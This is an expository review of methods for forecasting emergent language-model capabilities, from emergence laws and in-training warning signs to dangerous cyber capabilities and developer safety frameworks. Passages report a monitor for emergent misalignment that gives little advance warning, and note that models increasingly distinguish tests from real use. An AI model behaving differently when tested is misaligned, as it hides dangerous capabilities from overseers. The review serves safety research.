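Forecasting a score is fairly easy once it has begun to rise, but it is much harder to predict when a larger model will beat chance if every available model still performs at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, call this task emergence prediction and propose a method for it. Two other methods need weaker models to succeed at least occasionally.

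### Why chance-level scores are not enough

Snell and colleagues describe a benchmark score as a bent line in pretraining loss L:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the chance level, E is the loss at which the line bends (the point of emergence), and A is the slope after the bend. If every model has a loss above E, the formula gives B for all of them, regardless of A and the exact value of E. The scores then show only that E is below the lowest loss reached so far.

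Fitting a smooth curve to near-chance scores doesn't reliably predict when larger models will improve. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test rises from 25% to 100% along an S-shaped curve in log compute. Today's largest model could score about 0.3 points above chance on either a steep curve with its midpoint at 13 times that model's compute or a flatter one with its midpoint at 630 times. Even on a test as large as MMLU, guessing alone shifts scores by about that much, and changes in the probabilities of wrong options distort them further. *Signal and Noise* (2025) cites benchmarks on which models exceed chance only at large compute budgets as one reason small experiments can mislead developers.

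### An emergence law from finetuning

Finetuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it moves the point of emergence toward weaker models, and that more finetuning data moves it further. Their method extrapolates this shift back to a model without finetuning:

1. Take six to nine checkpoints from one pretraining run of a small model. They can stand in for models of different sizes, because models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about the same at equal loss, even after finetuning.
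2. Finetune each checkpoint on random subsets of the task's training data. The most useful subsets often have only a few hundred examples.
3. Fit the bent line to all the scores at once, but let the bend depend on the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

4. Set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The resulting E is the forecast for a model that receives only the prompt.

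The last step extrapolates a long way. With the made-up values k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.8, the bend is at a loss of 2.53 for 5,000 examples, 2.19 for 500 and 1.83 for a five-example prompt. A curve with α = 1 can also pass through the first two points, but it puts the third at 1.51. The smallest subsets that still show a bend therefore matter most, and Snell and colleagues weight them more heavily in the fit.

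They chose the formula because it fitted better than a power law in D itself. They don't know why finetuning moves the bend. On MMLU, changing the number of examples in the prompt had little effect. Adding a rank-one matrix (the simplest possible change) to weight matrices moved the bend about as far as full finetuning did. Finetuning might make an ability form sooner, or it might only bring out one the model already has.

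### Results and failures

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model for the fit. The larger models showed where the bend really was. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, they used CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true bend. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

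| Benchmark | Predicted bend | 90% interval | True bend | Largest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

The predictions in the table use all the small checkpoints. For the last column, the researchers removed the most advanced checkpoints and recorded how far ahead a forecast could still succeed.

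All four predictions are within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence, but on MMLU and CoLA that point lies outside the 90% interval, so the intervals are too narrow. On CoLA, the ability also appeared in weaker models than predicted, which is the worse error when the prediction is meant to give warning.

The fits are also sensitive to small changes in the data. The researchers drew two random samples for each amount of finetuning data. When they used only one, the error on CommonsenseQA was 1.56 nats with the first and 0.04 with the second. On MMLU, the error was 0.08 with two checkpoints removed and 0.66 with three. The lead of 3.9 on GSM8K comes from a forecast that succeeded with four checkpoints removed, although the forecast with three removed narrowly failed. On a new task, a forecaster wouldn't know which fit to trust.

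A harder case was APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of them with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.16% with 70 billion. After finetuning all three, Snell and colleagues predicted that the bend would come 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest, at about 325 billion parameters. Their interval was about 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion with a second method of estimating the uncertainty. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the forecast on. The success criterion is generous, because if 0.15 nats takes 4.6 times as many parameters, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of between two and three.

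### What a factor of four buys

A fourfold lead is short compared with the steps between models. The LLaMA 2 family goes from 13 to 70 billion parameters in a single step, a factor of 5.4. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs to train, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, roughly 70 times as much. A forecast based on GPT-3 with a fourfold lead would have covered only the first third of that distance on a logarithmic scale. The method could be more useful during a large training run, where a forecast made a quarter of the way through could reach the end.

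Forecasts in terms of loss must also be converted into forecasts in terms of model size, which can easily go wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying many settings of the learning rate and other training options at each size. No scaling law was visible with 4 settings per size. With 64, it was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. They warn that even then, small errors compound during extrapolation.

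Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A developer who changes the data between generations can no longer assume this. Snell and colleagues partly got around this problem for two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text by measuring the loss of both on the same outside text. Their method correctly predicted which version would score above chance on MMLU first.

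### Sampling until a weak model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* does without finetuning. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. With a power law for the loss per token, the success probability of a model of size N is

PU = exp(−c · N^(−α))

so log(−log PU) plotted against log N is a straight line. For example, suppose that a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with a billion succeeds once in 1,000. The line then predicts 1.6% at 10 billion parameters and 8% at 100 billion.

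*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. Fitting a separate curve to each question gave a predicted score of 5.987% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and the model scored 5.990%. That was the most accurate of four such predictions. For a second series of models, the predictions were 3% too high on HumanEval and 19% too high on guessing film titles from emojis. The predictions extrapolate to only 1.6 times as many parameters, and none of the actual scores exceeded 6%, so they don't extend into the steep part of the curve.

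The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds too often. Even for open-ended answers, success rates don't always follow the line. On five of eight tasks that require learning an unusual pattern from the prompt, they rose faster and faster relative to the line, which the paper calls accelerated emergence. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit. The paper fitted curves to the results on the accelerating tasks but did not predict those results.

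Its proposed explanation is that a model contains several circuits for the same task and that the best one determines the success rate. Suppose that −log PU for one circuit starts at 8 in a model with 100 million parameters and falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in size. For a second circuit, it starts at 40 and halves with each tenfold increase. The first circuit is the better one up to 10 billion parameters, so the measured success rates are 0.03% at 100 million, 0.07% at 1 billion and 0.15% at 10 billion. Extrapolating these rates gives 0.5% at a trillion parameters, but the second circuit would succeed 8% of the time at that size. The example shows how a precise fit to small models can miss a jump, although no one has confirmed that such circuits cause the acceleration.

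### Common factors across published models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) use existing models instead of training new ones. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and looked for the combinations of scores that varied most. Three combinations explained about 97% of the variation, and the first, a general average, explained nearly 80%. Within a family, this first combination rises in a nearly straight line with log compute. Families differ mainly in how high they score on it for a given amount of compute.

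Ruan and colleagues modeled the score on a new task as an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the three factors. They fitted the curve on models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and tested it on larger ones. On unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, two of the emergent tasks from 2022, the method worked much better than using training compute directly. It also worked on two arithmetic tasks, for which they lowered the cutoff because many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

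However, the three factors for a new model come from its own benchmark scores. The September test shows that the relationship between benchmarks was stable, which is useful for predicting results on an expensive test from cheaper ones. It did not predict how a model would perform before it was trained, which would also require forecasting the factors. Fitting the curve also requires some models that score at least slightly above chance on the target task.

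### Forecasts scored against later models

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, forecast the benchmark scores of AI agents in two steps. It used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbots, and then used the Elo rating to predict its benchmark score. For the beginning of 2026, it predicted that agents with low elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and that the best agents would score 87%. Elicitation is the effort that goes into prompts, tools and other software to get the most out of a model.

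The forecast was far too low for simple agents and somewhat too high for the best ones. Willison reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the problems with an agent that could only use a command line. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Apollo Research had expected elicitation to add 33 points, but these two scores differ by about 4. Some of the forecasters had thought the forecast too conservative because it ignored gains from letting models compute longer before answering. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* showed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a minimal agent.

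Human forecasters did no better on this benchmark. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, which was also too high. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they underestimated progress by a larger margin. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) found that forecasts of software skills made on January 14 already looked much too low by early March.

Such track records are hard to interpret because the tests change. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, better agent software and higher token limits raised scores significantly in February 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the evidence behind such forecasts and found changes in benchmark versions and test procedures, as well as few records that connect a model's capabilities to its compute. These forecasts are also easier than predicting emergence because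 they concern abilities that models already had to some degree. Howe froze forecasting rules in 2026 before scoring them on new training runs, but those rules predict when a skill forms within a run, not the model size at which it appears.

### Which solvable models give a warning

The solvable models disagree about whether anything measurable changes below a threshold.

| Model | State below the threshold | Possible warning |
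|---|---|---|
| Smooth success per token with exact-match scoring | Success is rare but possible | PassUntil |
| Two-parameter skills, as training time grows | The skill is weak but growing exponentially | Finetuning |
| Quantization model, as model size grows | The skill is absent | The order and frequency of other skills |
| Percolation | Only small clusters exist | Average cluster size |
| Symmetric door, as data grow | Guessing is the best possible | None in the outputs |
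| Positional and semantic attention, as data grow | The semantic overlap is zero | The loss of a semantic solution, if one can construct it |

The two-parameter skill model may explain why finetuning works. While a skill is weak, its strength grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its frequency in the data. If one pretraining example in 1,000 uses the skill, a finetuning step in which every example uses it strengthens the skill as much as 1,000 pretraining steps. The skill model gets the direction of the shift right but not its form, because the pretraining time saved is proportional to the number of finetuning steps instead of following a power of log D.

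In the quantization model, a network too small for a skill has none of it, so sampling its outputs does not reveal the skill. A forecaster would need to know the skill's frequency and how many skills fit into a given number of parameters. Nam and colleagues knew both for their parity skills, but only because they had set the frequencies themselves. Ruan and colleagues' approach is the nearest equivalent for real models, since it uses a model's other abilities to place it on a common scale.

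Percolation gives a warning, but a late one. Below the threshold, the average number of properties that chains connect to an entity exceeds the number linked to it directly by a factor of

1 / (1 − (links / threshold)²)

This factor is only 1.3 at half the threshold number of links, but 5.3 at 90%. Its inverse falls to zero at the threshold, so one could extrapolate the inverse to estimate where the threshold lies. A test on randomly chosen pairs would show almost nothing, because at 90% of the threshold an entity in Lubana and colleagues' language reaches only about 1% of its class's properties. The test questions would therefore have to target pairs within small clusters.

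The symmetric door is the hardest case for PassUntil because even an ideal learner can only guess when it has less than one example per weight. Finetuning could still help, since it adds examples. A learner with 0.8 examples per weight would reach the threshold after another 0.2, provided that it could still use the earlier ones. A forecaster could then locate the jump by varying the amount of extra data, even if the original model's answers showed no sign of it. Practical algorithms need more data than the ideal learner, so the threshold found this way would apply only to the training method used.

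## Warning signs within a single training run

The forecasts above compare several models or several amounts of data. To forecast an ability within a single training run, a developer would need something measurable that changes before the ability appears. Researchers have a general warning sign from physics for some transitions and have proposed others specifically for neural networks, but few studies have tested whether these signs work as forecasts.

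### Critical slowing down

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Let x be a system's distance from a stable state:

dx/dt = −k·x + noise

A disturbance shrinks as e^(−kt). If the noise strength is constant, the variance of x is proportional to 1/k, and the correlation between values of x a time t apart is e^(−kt). When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation after one time unit rises from 0.37 to 0.90. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) lists rising variance and longer-lasting correlations as the expected signs that k is approaching zero.

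In a magnet with no outside field, k reaches zero at the critical temperature, so this continuous transition gives a warning. A first-order transition may not, because the old state is still stable when another state becomes better. In the binary perceptron, slowing down would appear only where the metastable solution disappears, well after the best solution has changed, and only if the system were still in the old state. A chance fluctuation can move a system out of that state earlier. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that jumps caused by such fluctuations are not expected to show the usual rise in variance and autocorrelation. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describes systems in which both measures instead fall before a switch because the forces around the old state become steeper.

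The size of networks is a further problem. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable directions can mask the growth in variance. If a system has 1,000 directions with k = 1, and k falls to 0.1 in one of them, the variance in that direction grows tenfold, but the total variance grows by only 0.9%.

The theory also assumes a stable state that slowly loses its stability. But a saddle is unstable from the start, and a network on a loss plateau near one is already moving away from it. The useful warning sign there is slow growth in the right direction, as with the weights in the sparse parity experiments.

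### Progress measures from a known circuit

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly while a mechanism forms inside a network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out how the finished network did it. The network represents numbers as angles on a circle and scores each possible answer c with a sum of five waves:

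cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

All five waves peak at the right answer. One wave alone hardly distinguishes the right answer from some wrong answers. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, while the right answer gets 1. If the five waves have equal weights, their sum is 1.4 for that wrong answer and 5 for the right one.

This gave the researchers two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five waves remain in the output, and excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those waves are removed. The network memorized its training data in the first 1,400 epochs (passes over the data). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution.

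The circuit was therefore forming for thousands of epochs before the jump. But the five frequencies came from the finished network, so nobody could have computed these measures during the run. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behavior is retrospective in this way.

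### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, doesn't require researchers to know the mechanism. It describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings around a minimum shrinks as one tolerates less extra loss ε. Apart from logarithmic factors,

volume ∝ ε^λ

If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the weight can move a distance of ε^(1/2) either way before the loss exceeds ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, λ = 1/4. A low λ means that many changes to the weights barely raise the loss. To estimate λ, researchers move the weights randomly around their current values and measure the average rise in loss.

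Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ in a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model:

| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences, and the use of position |
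| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before the researchers could see this in the model's outputs or attention patterns. However, researchers can recognize a levelling-off only after it has happened, and they can't tell from λ which ability is forming. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in a fifth stage. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it occurred.

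The theory behind λ also gives an example of a jump without warning. In Bayesian learning from n examples, the favored solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of n · loss + λ · ln n. If a second solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10, it becomes the favored one at about 9,100 examples, even though neither solution changes at that point.

### Signs in the loss and the outputs

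In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for an early sign of grokking in the training loss. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they filtered the smooth trend out of the loss over the first 400 steps and measured how strongly the rest oscillated. The pattern of oscillation strength across settings resembled the pattern of accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. This measure could save researchers from finishing runs that will never generalize, but it predicts whether grokking will occur, not when. High learning rates can also increase oscillations without leading to grokking.

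Other indicators come more directly from physics. Howe describes a 2026 paper in which Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer derive spectral indicators, including an analogue of heat capacity, and apply them to four kinds of transition. In physics, heat capacity measures fluctuations in energy and peaks at many phase transitions. According to Howe, the paper gives no lead times or false-alarm rates.

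Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, compare the text a model writes before and after each point in training. One of their distances is

D = ½ · (sum over all texts x of |p(x) − q(x)|)

where p and q are the probabilities of a text before and after. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. The method needs no list of abilities, but it responds to any change in output. When the researchers varied a number in the prompt instead of the training time, Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer starts to split numbers there.

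Across Pythia's training, the outputs for short prompts showed peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak was a single checkpoint at which the outputs changed sharply and then returned almost to what they had been. Comparing six checkpoints on each side averages out such outliers, but with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, it also delays the result by more than 5,000 steps.

Arnold later applied this approach to emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues instead use internal activations to estimate how often a model will give misaligned answers. They measure how far the model has moved along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. On new datasets, their monitor missed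 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones.

However, the monitor gave almost no advance notice. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the change in behavior four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and after it four times. Because the monitor takes little computation, Nghiem and colleagues recommend it mainly for deciding when to run a full behavioral test. On a larger Qwen model, the same type of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint until they recalibrated it, after which it missed 16%.

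### Forecasting induction heads run by run

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Howe sets a stricter standard for warning signs. A forecaster must predict when the ability will appear, give a margin of error, and measure how often the warning sign occurs in runs where the ability never develops. Howe studies copying with induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The warning sign is the formation of the previous-token head that they rely on.

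Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. Howe counted the ability as present when the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign was a first-layer head's previous-token score reaching 0.10.

The rank correlation between alarm times and arrival times was 0.977, so runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired the ability earlier. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to arrival. An alarm based on the training loss also had a rank correlation of 0.977. But even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight, its median lead was only 50 steps, so it in effect detected the jump while it was happening.

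Howe used 15 of the runs to set a margin of error and tested it on the other 15. The resulting intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the arrival time in all 15 test runs. Arrival times across the 30 runs spanned 1,750 steps, so the alarm narrowed the forecast considerably.

Howe then ran two blind tests, publishing the rule before training the new models. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct in all 10 runs with wider networks and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

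### Why false alarms need their own runs

An alarm that sounded at step 1,000 of every run would have preceded the ability in all 30 runs. Only runs in which the ability never appears can show that such an alarm does not predict it. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) describes a related error in the study of collapsing systems. When a system collapses by chance, the fluctuation that causes the collapse can itself raise variance and autocorrelation. A researcher who looks only at systems that collapsed will count this rise as a successful warning.

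To check for false alarms, Howe trained 10 networks on a language without repetition, which gives them no reason to form induction heads, and five networks with a single layer, which cannot form them. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. Stopping runs early would not have been enough, because an alarm might have correctly predicted an ability that would have appeared later.

This was an easy test, since without repeated text neither an induction head nor a previous-token head helps the network. Howe then built a language in which the next token also depends on the previous one, so that a previous-token head is useful even without induction heads. In 10 runs on this language where induction heads could not form, the alarm sounded every time.

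The corrected alarm required both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same test. The improvement alone had also caused premature alarms in two of 10 runs. The combined rule produced no false alarms in either language. In the 10 runs on the new language that did acquire the ability, it ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all of Howe's language experiments, suitable versions of the alarm produced no false alarms in the 33 runs without the ability, though this is still statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

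### When calibration fails

The fixed lead of 975 steps depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made it more than twice as long. Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to arrival, about 84%, and replaced the rule with one that predicts arrival at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This rule was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, nearly as wide as the whole spread of arrival times in the original 30 runs.

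Calibration failed more seriously in Howe's 466 grokking runs. Thresholds did not transfer between modular arithmetic and handwritten digits in either direction. An alarm based on the weight norm gave no advance warning when an intervention held the norm at values where ordinary runs never generalize. A spectral probe that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning raised false alarms in new runs and turned out to have been detecting mainly the interventions.

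Larger public models provide only partial support. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo, the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability. But the five Pythia models that Howe examined all acquired the ability at the same saved checkpoint, so they can't show whether the head predicts differences between runs.

The successful forecasts all concern one ability with a known precursor, in networks small enough to train dozens of times. Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models have only one run and no matching runs in which the ability cannot form. They could create such runs at a smaller scale by removing the training data that an ability needs, but they would first have to know which ability to look for and which data to remove.

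## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

Howe's alarms predict a harmless ability, copying text. Developers would rather have notice of a dangerous one, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems. The argument that solvable models can help with this makes four claims:

1. Dangerous capabilities can arrive abruptly.
2. Some measurable quantity, an order parameter, tracks how far the capability has formed.
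3. Researchers can calculate or extrapolate the threshold at which it arrives.
4. The warning comes early enough to act on.

If capabilities never arrived abruptly, ordinary trend lines would be enough to forecast them. If any of the other claims fails, a theory of transitions might explain a jump afterwards but wouldn't give useful warning of it.

### Practical jumps without a transition

Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and a single failure ends it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability p^10.

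| Success per step | Success of one attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | over 0.99 |

Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the probability that one attempt succeeds from 0.11 to 0.60. The attack goes from usually failing to usually working without any skill having to form suddenly inside the model. The formula is the same as for exact match, with actions in place of tokens, and an attacker may gain nothing from completing nine of ten steps.

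The jump also depends on how many attempts the user gets. For someone who can try 20 times without being stopped, most of the rise in the chance of succeeding at least once comes between p = 0.6 and p = 0.8, where the success rate in a single-attempt test would still be 11% or less.

Real agents can repair some of their mistakes. If an agent with p = 0.8 notices half of its failed steps and retries each of those once, its chance of success rises to 0.88 per step and 0.28 for the whole attack. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things leading systems still found hard. Better error recovery could therefore make many long tasks feasible at around the same time.

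Dangerous capabilities can arrive abruptly in the sense that matters for harm. But this is weak support for a theory of phase transitions, since the abruptness can be calculated from just the success rate per step and the number of steps. The best evidence for a bend in continuous scores comes from exams such as MMLU, which don't test dangerous tasks.

### What to measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their pretraining losses and use them to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

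This forecast predicts when something will happen, but not what. Loss is a control parameter and doesn't measure how far any one ability has developed. The loss window is also narrow. If the losses are per token and use natural logarithms, a drop from 0.76 to 0.69 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 0.47 to 0.50.

Learning a rare ability would hardly change a model's average loss. If exploit code makes up one token in 100,000, and learning to write it lowers the loss on those tokens by 1, the average loss falls by 0.00001. The ability might still appear at a predictable loss, as improvement on MMLU did in Du and colleagues' models, but finding that loss would require testing models above and below it.

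Comparing developers is even harder. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measured its losses on its own internal source code. Other developers would need a common text collection, because a loss threshold holds only for a particular text and tokenizer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. Loss also leaves out part of what makes recent models capable, because step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower it, as overfeed.news reports OpenAI saying.

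The best argument for using loss is that the alternatives are worse. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organization that tests AI agents, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but prefers it to compute alone. Developers keep getting more out of the same compute, and loss captures at least some of that gain.

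Another option is to look inside the network. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares studying finished models to an autopsy and recommends watching for precursors of unsafe behavior during training, while developers can still intervene. This would supply a true order parameter. So far, though, the successful warnings have been for induction heads, whose precursor researchers already knew.

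For a dangerous task, the most practical substitute for a measure of internal structure is probably the model's success rate on the task's separate steps. This rate measures only behavior, but it starts to rise long before the success rate on the whole task does.

### What a calculated threshold would require

Physicists can calculate thresholds because they choose the task, the data and the training method. A developer worried about cyberattacks has much less information to base such a calculation on.

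| A solvable model needs | A real case supplies |
|---|---|
| A named skill | A broad ability with many steps, which different models may complete in different ways |
| The skill's frequency or structure in the data | Unknown precursors scattered through the training data |
| A fixed training method | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning, with methods that change between models |
| Outputs that depend only on the trained weights | Tools, repeated attempts and longer reasoning when people use the model |

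Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, so the model partly determines which data it trains on. None of the solvable models above covers this kind of training. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more compute to produce an answer.

Changes made when a model is used are even harder to capture in a training threshold. In the ten-step example, the ability to notice and retry failed steps raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.28. Better software around the model could add that ability after release. A forecast based on training compute would then be wrong even if it described the training perfectly.

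Extrapolation arguably doesn't need a full theory. Emergence laws extrapolate performance on some benchmarks without one, at up to about four times the compute. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted and staff checked, also finds real predictive signal in scaling laws and compute trends. But it adds that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to calibrate its methods. So few forecasts of dangerous capabilities have come due that nobody can say how often they have been right.

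Developers can act without knowing the threshold. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Taking precautions under this kind of uncertainty makes a precise forecast less necessary, though some of the precautions turn out to be unneeded.

### How much time a warning must buy

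OpenAI's experience with its model Astra gives some idea of how much time a developer needs. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems from a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", the level below.

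Eight months before the August finding, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its coming models would probably reach High. But OpenAI attributed the August finding to tests and expert judgment, and on September 1, after more tests, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

Putting safeguards in place took longer than running the tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by August 18 the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting for more secure environments. To be useful, a warning would have had to come at least weeks earlier, and possibly months.

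Howe's alarms sounded after about 84% of the time it took for the ability to appear. If that proportion held for an ability that appeared on day 60 of a training run, developers would have about ten days' warning. A forecast made at a quarter of the compute at which the ability appears could come on day 15, giving 45 days' warning, if the run used compute at a steady rate. No one has shown that either method works for a dangerous capability or for reinforcement learning.

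However, stopping a run takes much less time than securing it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Even a short warning is useful to a developer who is willing to stop first and build the safeguards afterwards. Stopping delays the work, though, and a company under competitive pressure may be tempted to wait for firmer evidence.

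### What developers act on

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating blocks deployment until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy the model. Timing therefore matters much more for Critical capabilities, because a test at the end of training comes too late for safeguards to be in place during training.

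A finding about capability triggers that framework, whereas OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those under the EU AI Act, depends on compute thresholds set in law. A compute trigger is useful because developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, but the same amount of compute produces more capability as methods improve.

OpenAI has since proposed earlier checks. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company concedes that these safety arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". In November, it proposed a series of capability thresholds that developers would judge partly by perplexity. The hardest part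 of the forecast is still missing because OpenAI did not specify the first cutoff, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

International scientific assessments are similarly cautious. Bengio and colleagues call the pace of progress hard to predict and consider a slowdown, steady growth and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030. They also warn that tests before deployment could miss dangerous capabilities, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities that they discussed with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. These include assessing dangerous capabilities, predicting progress and defining thresholds for action. They want more precise risk measurement partly to reduce "the need for large safety margins", but developers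 need wider margins until measurement improves.

### Smooth trends and a shelved model

Those who emphasize smooth trends are right that planning depends on them. Hiring security staff and building isolated computer systems take months, and a trend can show that they will be needed even if it can't show when. OpenAI's December 2025 warning was useful in this way.

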